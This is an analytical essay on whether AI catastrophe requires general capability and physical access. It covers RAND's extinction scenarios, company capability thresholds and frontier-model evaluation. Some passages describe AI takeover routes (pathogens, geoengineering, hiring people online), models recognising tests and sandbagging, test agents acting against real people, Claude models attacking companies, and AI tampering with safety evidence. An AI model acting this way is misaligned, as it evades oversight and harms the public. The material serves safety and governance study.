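Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on Yudkowsky's argument, notes that the fallacy may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Because these readers are wary of detailed stories, they will readily accept the tiny probability that results from multiplying the probabilities of many stages.

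### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. He left out alternative routes from freezing to revival because he saw only one serious one. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched several unlikely things come true.

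Kaufman also defended the method, pointing out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step. He thought this worked much better than guessing the total. Two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails. But a business can count thousands of visitors at every step, and there is no such record for AI takeovers. Kaufman's comparison supports breaking a forecast into stages more than it supports trusting the number that comes from multiplying them.

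Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will end up near 1 in $2^n$, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

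Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version of his argument, which also came to about 5%. The match is weak evidence against the bias, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions. Soares's numbers are more informative. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so splitting the argument lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the bias. That drop is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%, so most of their disagreement must be about AI, as Soares himself said.

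Soares's stronger objection concerns which outcome a forecaster chooses to split into conditions. Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on six conditions, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. A forecaster could equally make survival depend on several conditions. In Soares's example, which uses made-up numbers, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance of survival. Anyone who uses gates should try both versions, since a list of gates always presents disaster as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

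Carlsmith replied to Soares that some events do require several separate things, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. For such an event, multiplying the probabilities is correct and the result should be tiny. If several premises share a cause, he would make the cause a premise and estimate it directly. That approach seems right for AI gates too. A forecaster could first estimate how likely general learning methods are to master physical work, then estimate the gates separately for the case where they do and the case where they don't.

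The "any route" rule has the opposite bias. If ten independent routes each have a 50% chance of being open, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is, so a pessimist can reach near-certainty just by thinking of more routes. Many routes on such lists also depend on the same assumption, for instance that an AI can outwit every defender, and if that assumption is false, they all fail.

### The RAND extinction study

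To find out which gates a disaster requires, someone has to work out how an AI could cause that particular disaster, because arithmetic can't show it. RAND, the American research organisation, did this for human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

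They examined three methods, starting with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team considered a government giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving officials, and an AI taking control of the weapons without permission. None led to extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland, so some people would most likely survive.

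RAND found the pathogen scenario harder to dismiss and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

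The third method was malicious geoengineering. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide would not do. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers were unsure what AI would add to this method.

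Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of four capabilities. These capabilities roughly correspond to Virk's gates.

| What RAND says the AI would need | Closest gate in Virk's essay |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing human extinction | Gate 4, although wanting to survive is a different goal |
| Control of key physical systems, such as launch equipment or chemical plants | Gate 2 |
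| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Gate 3, loosely: people won't switch off an AI they don't suspect |
| The ability to keep running without people | None; it resembles Cotra's self-sufficient AI |

RAND's list does not include general-purpose capability, but an AI could hardly deceive officials, organise a chemical industry and maintain its own power supply without it.

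The rule that all four capabilities are necessary fits pathogens best. If a pathogen killed most people, power stations would stop, and an AI that depended on them would stop before it reached the survivors. The rule fits geoengineering less well, and The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities for that scenario: organising the manufacture, hiding it, and having extinction as the objective. Once enough gas is in the air, the planet will go on heating whether or not the AI is still running, so an AI that didn't care about its own survival might manage without the fourth capability.

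RAND also considered combinations of methods, which fit poorly with a list of open or shut gates because two methods that each fall short could be enough together. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors lived. A small population living through the collapse of society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

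Vermeer thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposed halting AI development because people value its benefits. He recommended steps that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving pandemic monitoring.

### Control takes less than extinction

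The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom kill the whole population, because they only have to break its resistance. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed.

The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. On this reckoning, killing roughly 0.01% of the population was enough to make the country surrender.

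That percentage is misleading. Germany had invaded four days earlier, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch commanders gave in to a large army that was already in the country and could plainly do much worse. An AI would need an equally credible threat, which already requires a great deal of physical power. German control also didn't last. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and Allied armies had freed the country by May 1945. If an AI took over the whole world, no outside army could come to the rescue, but the AI would first have had to defeat every existing army.

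The occupation supports the Observatory's broader argument. The Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population, using Dutch officials, police and railways. A conqueror that controls the administration can get people to do much of its physical work.

The Observatory is right that control requires less than extinction, but its example doesn't give a usable estimate of how much less. Its reply shows that the list of gates depends on the outcome, but doesn't refute RAND, which asked only about extinction. An AI that wanted control would not need extinction as a goal. It might not need to survive without people either, since they could still run the power stations. That would leave two of RAND's four requirements, physical control and the ability to persuade and hide.

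The Observatory also objected that RAND had examined only three methods, when a very advanced AI might find another. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but no one can estimate how difficult an undescribed method would be.

### Catastrophe without robots

Physical-world access is itself an "any route" gate, because an AI can act through networks, people or machines. In its pathogen scenario, for example, RAND said the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots.

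Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of having good enough robots, a 60% chance of getting enough human help and an 80% chance of reaching enough equipment over networks. These figures are again only illustrative. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.2) \approx 94\%$$

In the first example, with four independent gates, raising the probability of physical access from 50% to 94% increases the chance that all four are open from 6.25% to about 12%. If robots were the only route to physical access, that chance would be less than 4%. On these numbers, people who judge the physical gate by the state of robotics can underestimate the danger by a factor of about three.

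The 94% is probably too high because the routes share causes. An AI that is good at deceiving people will find it easier to get passwords, and a company that monitors its AI well can block both routes at once. If the harder routes opened only when the easiest one did, the chance would be 80%, the same as for the easiest route alone. Shared causes therefore lower the chance that at least one gate opens, although they raise the chance that all of them do.

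The routes also differ in what they can achieve. Hired workers can post parcels, repair pumps or do laboratory work, but an AI that kills people with a pandemic loses this labour as they die. This is why RAND's pathogen scenario ends with a need for robots or some other way to keep going. An AI that wanted to control people rather than kill them would not have this problem.

Soares thought machinery mattered very little. He argued that an AI with only an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks, including laboratory work, without meeting them. In his view, the real limit was the quality of the AI's thinking, and a sufficiently capable AI could design tiny machines and have unsuspecting people make the first parts.

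Carlsmith was less sure. In the same exchange, he said the usual takeover stories depended heavily on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, and that without these it was harder to explain how an AI could win through persuasion, economic success or captured conventional weapons. But he added that methods nobody has thought of yet might be the largest category.

After the break-ins of 2026, skilled hacking by AI is no longer speculative, though those incidents fell far short of the unlimited access the takeover stories require. There is still no comparable evidence that an AI could design working nanomachines or direct a large secret project through strangers.

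### Narrow AI in human hands

Virk's example of an AI built only for drone strikes suggested that a catastrophe might not need general-purpose AI. That is clearly possible if people are directing the AI, because they can supply whatever it lacks, including goals, hands, general intelligence and maintenance of the equipment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, distinguishes such "misuse risks" from takeover by a power-seeking AI. Its examples include an extinction-level war fought with AI that does exactly what its owners want. In these cases, people supply the destructive objective, which is the first of RAND's requirements.

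Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine the military dangers of autonomous weapon swarms and of AI used in or around nuclear forces, and they describe six ways AI could raise nuclear risk. A swarm's software has to navigate, recognise targets and coordinate with other drones, but it doesn't need to be able to write essays or learn a new job.

A nuclear warning system can be dangerous with even less general capability and physical access. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches and reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The software was far narrower than any AI discussed here, and its only physical access was through officers who might have believed it. A narrow AI in the same position could help start a nuclear war, which would be an immense catastrophe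 even if RAND is right that it would leave survivors.

Cyberattacks are a less clear case. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises earlier writers for tracing the danger to a misaligned superintelligence while neglecting the potential of existing AI. These agents may well run on general-purpose models, so the paper is better evidence that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence than that it doesn't require general-purpose capability.

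Many of these dangers don't depend on AI passing a gate, because people could start a nuclear war or release a pathogen before AI existed. A contributor to a Federation of American Scientists project on existential risk calls AI a "force multiplier" across such risks. For these dangers, it is more useful to ask how much AI changes the odds. If the yearly chance of some disaster were 1% without AI and 1.2% with it (invented figures), AI would account for a sixth of the total risk without having passed a gate at any particular moment.

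The requirements therefore have to be set out separately for each danger.

| Danger | General-purpose AI | Physical-world access |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false warning | Not needed | Officers or launch systems that act on the warning |
| Mass attack by people using autonomous weapons | Not needed | Weapons that people build and release |
| AI takes lasting control of humanity | Very probably needed | Networks and people might be enough at first |
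| AI kills everyone and keeps running | Needed | Robots that can maintain power stations and computers |

Only the danger in the last row comes close to fitting Virk's rule that every gate must open. A government that waited for both general-purpose AI and capable robots before acting would be too late for the first two dangers and possibly for the third.

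## Company thresholds based on dangerous capabilities

The large AI companies already set separate requirements for different dangers. A company identifies a particular harm, works out which ability would let a model contribute to it, tests new models for that ability, and applies a set of safeguards to those that have it. None of these companies waits until its models are general-purpose or have robot bodies before adding safeguards.

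A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company should add safeguards. For example, a model might give a person with little training enough help to make and release a pathogen and deliberately start an epidemic. A company can test for this ability by measuring how far novices get with the model's help on a harmless task of similar difficulty. If they get too far, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers and tightens security to prevent theft of the model.

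### Tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) explains how to choose these thresholds, which it calls tripwires. Each tripwire is part of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X (the tripwire), the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if they aren't ready. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed commitments of this kind, but with little explanation of how they had chosen the tripwires.

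Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability, in wide use without safeguards, would add to the risks that society already faces.
- The safeguards are difficult to build. If they are quick and cheap, the developer should simply add them as soon as the risk looks plausible.
- The possible damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
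- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many real harms. For example, AI could be very useful for fraud, but banks would notice the early cases and invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before losses became catastrophic.

Six candidate capabilities remain. Two involve chemical or biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging ones. Two involve hacking: greatly improving a moderately resourced state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The fifth is making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and the sixth is automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

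Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the first biological tripwire, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use easier ones, such as questions about biology. An easier test is useful if any model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. But a model that passes may still be far from dangerous, so easy tests become less informative as models improve. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as though the model might well have the dangerous ability.

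He imagines the AI as a remote worker who can write, plan and use the internet but has no body. The biological tripwires are based on the realistic assumption that the AI can already act in the physical world through people, who will do the laboratory work on its instructions.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold specifies a level of expected harm, based on likelihood and severity, that is considered unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

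The two kinds of threshold can work together. Suppose $n$ people a year try to build a biological weapon. Each succeeds with probability $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with a model's full help, and safeguards let a share $s$ of them get that help. The expected number of extra successes a year is

$$\Delta = n\,s\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

If society accepts at most one extra success per thousand years, and 100 people try each year, then $s(p_1 - p_0)$ must stay at or below 1 in 100,000. Without safeguards, the model reaches its capability threshold once it raises each person's chance by that amount. If the safeguards stop 99% of these people from getting help, the model can raise the others' chances by up to 1 in 1,000. The risk threshold therefore determines both how capable a model can be before it needs safeguards and how strong those safeguards must be.

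All these numbers are invented. The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody knows the real ones. If the estimate of $n$ is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result. Koessler and colleagues add that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, that AI has too many good and bad uses to tally easily, and that someone has to decide how much harm the benefits justify.

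Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would tie companies' decisions to what society cares about and help direct safety spending to where it reduces risk most. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. And because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it avoids locking in ones that turn out to be poor.

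Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems right while risk estimates are so poor, since a company can test what a model does more reliably than it can predict what criminals will do. Setting a risk threshold still matters, because without a stated level of acceptable risk, outsiders can check whether a company followed its capability threshold but not whether that threshold was sensible. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the acceptable level of risk, and would use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply, only as an initial filter.

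### The three frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still used version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a replacement was coming. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2025.

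| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Handled under other policies | Yes |
| AI working against its developers | Yes, depending on its role and access | Under research, no threshold | Yes, in a more exploratory form |
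| General-purpose capability | No | No | No |
| Robots | Only as a field of research that AI might automate | No | No |

The companies disagree most about persuasion, which Karnofsky included among his tripwires, and about cyberattacks. Anthropic tests and restricts its models' hacking skills, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no cyber threshold, even though the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved hacking.

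OpenAI defines two levels of capability: High, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open unprecedented new ones. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists what the 2025 version requires when a model reaches High. In biology, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, before releasing it, against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably also needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model when many employees use it. In AI research, High triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

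For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including filters, vetting of users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways round the filters. If AI can automate research, the requirements are broader. Anthropic would then keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, check for dangerous behaviour by staff as well as models, and submit its risk report to an outside reviewer.

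Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace.

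Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing a biological threshold alone does not commit Anthropic to a delay. The company can still choose to pause.

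The argument about competitors is reasonable for one company, but every company can make it. If they all do, none will honour a threshold alone, and thresholds can't slow the industry down even if companies test for the right capabilities. Anthropic accepts this when it recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

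### General-purpose capability and robots in company thresholds

The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to being thresholds for general-purpose capability. They concern one occupation, but an AI that can do all of that work could help produce the other dangerous capabilities quickly. Karnofsky left out research in other fields partly because he thought AI's ability to do AI research would be a good early warning that it could soon do research in those fields.

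Anthropic treats its version as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If the usual yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by $g$, the doubled rate multiplies it by

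$$g \times g = g^2$$

so a ninefold yearly gain becomes an 81-fold one. This is much stricter than making each researcher twice as productive, which might speed up progress only a little if experiments have to wait for chips.

Anthropic's policy lists robotics, along with energy, weapons development and AI itself, as a field in which fast automated research could threaten international security. The concern is that an AI might design better robots, whether or not it can control one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports results from a simulated test of robot control, but no safeguard depends on the score.

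Access matters more in another of Anthropic's thresholds, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A model could therefore cross the threshold without any change in its abilities if a company gave it a more important job. Anthropic mainly has in mind AI used inside AI companies, where it could interfere with the training of its successors, and, later, AI used in governments. The threshold is about digital access, but the same approach would suit physical access, since connecting a model to a power station can also make the same model more dangerous.

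In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders went further towards a limit on general ability when they wrote, in *People must remain in control of the future*, of a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This is a principle rather than a threshold, which would need a level and a test.

### Why companies choose specific harms

Companies can choose safeguards more easily when a threshold is based on a specific harm. If a model can help make a pathogen, filters for dangerous biology are an obvious response. If a model becomes 10% better across all kinds of work, no particular safeguard follows, and restricting the whole model would also block its legitimate uses. A specific harm is also easier to test for. Experts can at least design a laboratory task and see whether novices complete it with a model's help, whereas people disagree about whether AGI has arrived,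 so that question would be a poor basis for a release decision.

OpenAI turned similar considerations into five formal criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring all five keeps the list of relevant capabilities short, but requiring measurability is risky because a danger can be serious even if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI partly allows for this by keeping a separate list of abilities for further research, which includes acting independently over long periods, self-copying without human help, and undermining safeguards. Several of these resemble Virk's third and fourth gates.

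Anthropic once had a threshold for self-copying too. In October 2024 it downgraded this to a prompt for further testing, because it had come to believe that the ability, at the level originally chosen, did not require its stricter safeguards. The change shows the disadvantage of basing a threshold on a general ability without a particular harm in mind, because the company may conclude that no action is needed when a model acquires the ability.

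### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic believes the main barrier is expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and well-trained recent PhDs could use it in place of one of those specialists, from the weapon's design to its release. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

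Companies have to test for CB-2 by evaluating parts of the work and judging how much the results prove, because they can't have a team build the weapon. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it had vetted, and released Claude Fable 5.1, a version with safeguards, to the public. Its biological safeguards were the same as those for an earlier Fable model.

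The decision on the earlier Mythos 5 was also close. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state's ability to develop such weapons. Mythos 5 would have been an even closer call under that wording. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Replacing a rare specialist is harder than giving a skilled team significant help. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but outsiders will find it harder to trust a company's promise if the company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it.

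*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it considered only CB-1 met. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks in making a weapon, which would make decisions in the grey area easier to predict. Acting before a threshold is clearly crossed is sensible, but it means that officially crossing it changes less. If Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's policy would have required protections at least as strong as its existing ones over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. The policy would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

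Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model that month. Constantin reports that the new monitoring required about 20% more computation.

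The threshold worked in the sense that a test result led to expensive new protections within weeks. But an if-then commitment is supposed to settle the details beforehand, and OpenAI seems to have settled many of them after it already had a model that might need the protections.

### Gains in ability after testing

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that company tests, which use a particular model, particular tools and a limited budget, are becoming less informative about what people will later be able to do with the model. They call improvements that don't come from training a better model "non-model gains", and they think these now account for a larger share of progress.

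An inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, for example by letting it reason longer or try many answers. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Repetition alone can make a great difference, because each extra attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds, just as each independent route to a disaster raises the chance that one occurs.

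Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each independent attempt. A tester who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a chance above 99%. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because the attacker can check at once whether each one succeeded. They work less well for pathogens, where every check takes days in a laboratory. The same extra computation should therefore weaken a cyber threshold more than a biological one.

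A systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, instructions or a team of agents that divide up the work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a debugger and a program for browsing code, and became the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group also built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. Building such a system costs far less than developing a new model, and once its design is public, anyone can copy it.

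An asset gain depends on something that the tester doesn't have. A government, for example, could give a model secret research on pathogens, a list of undisclosed software flaws or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would, but outsiders don't know how much classified material would help. Only a few organisations hold such assets, so this gain is rarer than the others and very hard for a company to test.

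Embodiment means using a model to control a machine with sensors and moving parts, which makes the model's mistakes physical. A chatbot tricked into ignoring its rules produces forbidden text, while a robot tricked the same way may hit someone. People can connect a model to a machine long after its safety tests, as an OpenAI employee did by attaching Astra to a cheap robot arm and having it paint a bridge. That experiment was harmless, but it took very little equipment. A company that tested only the model's text could not have learned how well the model would control the arm.

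A test result could also become out of date in two ways without anyone deliberately modifying anything. First, a model that keeps learning after release might lose its safety training or pick up dangerous skills. Lasting learning is the main requirement of Virk's first gate that models do not yet meet, so a model that fully passed the gate would also be the hardest to certify in advance. Second, widespread use can create dangers that no single copy poses, for instance when thousands of agents in a financial market share a flaw and react to one another.

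### Remedies and objections

Goemans and colleagues want companies to test what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because nobody can find the absolute limit of a model's ability. For hacking, a company might run one test with the budget of a criminal gang and another with the budget of a state. The researchers also want companies to repeat tests after release when someone publishes a better technique, and to forecast how much ability the tests have missed.

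Their other remedies involve people and organisations outside the team that trains the model.

| Source of the gain | Suggested remedies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More computation in use | Cloud companies look for suspicious use; developers review extended reasoning before release | Privacy law, and dangerous use may look like ordinary heavy use |
| Added tools and systems | Builders of the most capable systems test them too; agents carry identification and have limited access | A huge number of builders, most of them harmless |
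| Restricted assets | Developers work with national security agencies on testing | Secrecy, and results that may not apply elsewhere |
| Embodiment | Developers test with robot makers and share responsibility along the supply chain | Different machines have different risks |
| Continual learning | Monitoring after release | The model may change between checks |
| Widespread use | Multi-agent tests and rules for how agents interact | Few ways to predict effects across a whole society |

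They also recommend preparing society for the cases that get through. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which would stop some attackers regardless of which model they used or how they had improved it.

One objection is that the model remains the main limit, since most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, run on the best models or nearly the best. Goemans and colleagues answer that even if only the best models have the most advanced abilities, cheap improvements to weaker models give more people access to dangerous abilities. They want the new measures to complement tests of models. Their answer is convincing for harms that need only moderate ability. But for harms at the limit of what AI can do, such as designing a novel pathogen, testing the best models still deserves most of the effort.

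A safety margin would also help, but nobody knows how large it should be. With a margin, a company would act when a model's measured ability plus the expected later gain reached the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective training computation. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to set a figure confidently, and has since required a broader argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. The change reflected the limits of the science, but outsiders mostly can't check this judgement the way they could check a number.

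Critics also consider many of the remedies premature or impractical. Organisational rules can turn into box-ticking, and cloud monitoring faces serious legal and technical obstacles. Goemans and colleagues concede most of this but reply that it would be worse to start preparing only after model tests had clearly failed. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, and several of their proposals would assign work to cloud companies, system builders and governments. They may be the right ones to do it, since a model's developer can't see everything that others build. But these organisations have less reason than a developer to welcome the argument.

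### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also fail before anyone adds a tool or a robot arm, because a model may realise that it is being tested and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports a test of a pre-release model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

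The 96% figure is a problem mainly for thresholds that depend on how a model chooses to behave, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI that works against its developers. Part of the evidence for safety under that threshold is that models show no tendency to deceive or sabotage, but good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would behave when it thought nobody was checking. The figure does not mean that the model cheated in 96% of cases. A sensible person in a contrived situation would also wonder whether it was a test, and might behave the same either way.

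Tests of ability are less exposed to deception, since a model can mislead them only by deliberately underperforming. Researchers call this sandbagging, and OpenAI lists it for further study. A model can't complete a difficult task without the ability to do so, so a test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. But sandbagging makes the test less reliable for showing that a model hasn't.

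The size of the effect depends on how often a dangerous model would hide. Let $d$ be the chance, before testing, that a model has the dangerous ability, and $c$ the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there. If a harmless model never triggers the test, the chance that a model is dangerous after the test finds nothing is

$$\frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)}$$

If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test reveals that ability 90% of the time when the model does its best, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If a dangerous model would underperform half the time and escape detection whenever it did, a clean result lowers the chance only to 12%. If it would always underperform, the chance stays at 20% and the test is useless. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that current models hide dangerous abilities this often. But a company that relies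 on clean results needs to estimate how often a dangerous model would underperform, and the model's own behaviour in tests is poor evidence of that.

More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognize as tests, but they can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers would have it, and in August 2026 it reported that the agents had taken sustained action against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its work. Tighter controls protect the public, but they may also make a test look less like the real world. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's hacking incidents,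 Claude models attacked real companies after being told that everything around them was simulated.

Companies are responding by asking for more than test results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, as well as before a model's release. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It recommends that once AI can automate research, anyone judging its safety should consider that AI may have tampered with much of the evidence.

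Monitoring a model in use is the natural backup to testing, but the AI Security Institute found that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening too. Limits on what a model can reach depend less on its honesty. A model with no connection to a laboratory or a power station does not gain one by hiding its abilities in a test, although it may still find a person or a badly configured network that provides one.

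## Laws and proposals based on general capability

Legislators have mostly based their rules on how much computation went into training a model. Although a model may recognise a safety test and behave differently, it can't change that amount. The rules usually apply if the model is general-purpose and its developer trained it with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs.

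### The European Union's two steps

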